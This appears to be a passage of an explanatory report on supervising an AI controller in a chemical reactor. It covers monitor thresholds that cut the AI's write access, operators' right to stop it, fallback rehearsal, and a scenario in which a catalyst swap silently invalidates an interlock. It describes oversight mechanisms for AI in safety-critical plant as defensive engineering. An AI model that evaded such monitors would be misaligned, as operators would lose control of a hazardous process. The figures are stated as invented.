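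Automatic responses are best where minutes matter. People can handle slower responses, as long as the person responsible is not also under pressure to keep the AI running. Operators must be able to stop the AI without asking anyone, and the company should tell them before the trial that they can.

Thresholds that are too strict cause unnecessary handovers, which carry their own risks. Suppose the reactor runs three batches a day, and measurement error pushes the estimate above 35% in one batch out of 100. Acting on every such result would stop the AI about 11 times a year. Requiring two consecutive results reduces this to about once in nine years if the errors are independent (own arithmetic), but it lets real drift continue for another batch. The separate 40% limit covers faster changes.

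An automatic switch like Google's would help on the reactor only if its constraint covered the build-up of unreacted material, because the temperature rises too late for the switch to be useful.

The company also has to rehearse the fallback at different points in a batch, including with a cold vessel. At Yokkaichi, staff say they could return to the current model if a new one failed. This is sensible after a bad update, but it doesn't help if the plant has changed in a way that neither version's training covered. CISA and its partners warn that hard-to-explain AI can take longer to repair, so ordinary control may have to run the plant for weeks.

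Operators therefore need to keep their skills. If manual control at Yokkaichi still requires an adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have to make 96 a day (own arithmetic). Anyone who joined after the AI took over may have had little practice. One employee there considers the AI 100% reliable, and people that confident may see little reason to practise.

### A new catalyst on the reactor

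Suppose the company buys a cheaper catalyst with the same chemical description, and the reaction runs more slowly with it. The new figures are invented too, and apply to the fastest feed the pump can deliver:

| Vessel temperature | Unreacted share with the new catalyst | Highest temperature if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|
| 75 °C | 65% | 172.5 °C |
| 80 °C | 45% | 147.5 °C |
| 85 °C | 35% | 137.5 °C |

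A vessel at 75 °C could reach 135 °C with the old catalyst, but now it could exceed the 170 °C limit. The interlock still stops the feed below 75 °C, and it would pass every functional test because its thermometer, relay and switch all work. But its setting is based on a reaction rate that no longer applies.

If the purchasing department reports the change, the reviewers send the new catalyst to the laboratory before anyone uses it. The company can't raise the interlock setting to 80 °C and also run the reactor at 80 °C, because small temperature fluctuations would keep stopping the feed. It could instead run the reactor at 85 °C, set the interlock to 80 °C and let the AI choose between 83 and 87 °C. Even if the vessel warmed from 80 to 87 °C before any of the unreacted material reacted, it would reach only 154.5 °C (own arithmetic).

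This assumes that the contents still decompose at 170 °C, which the laboratory has to check because a catalyst can affect decomposition as well. The cold-feed alarm also needs a new limit, because unreacted material now builds up faster in a cold vessel and the operator has less than the original 40 minutes. The AI learned from batches with the old catalyst, so it returns to the simulator and then repeats the later stages.

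The purchasing department might instead record the catalyst as a like-for-like replacement, so no review takes place. The monitor is then the main chance to discover the problem. In the first batch at 80 °C, its estimate rises above 40%, and it stops the feed and removes the AI's write access. If the cooling failed at that point, the vessel would still stay below 147.5 °C. The company learns that the reaction has changed before a cold vessel tests the interlock.

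Switching off the AI does not solve the problem, because an operator or a stuck cooling valve could also cool the vessel to 75 °C while the feed runs. The company should let the material already in the vessel react under full cooling, and not start another batch with this catalyst until it has corrected the interlock. The ordinary controllers run the new recipe until the AI has passed through the stages again.
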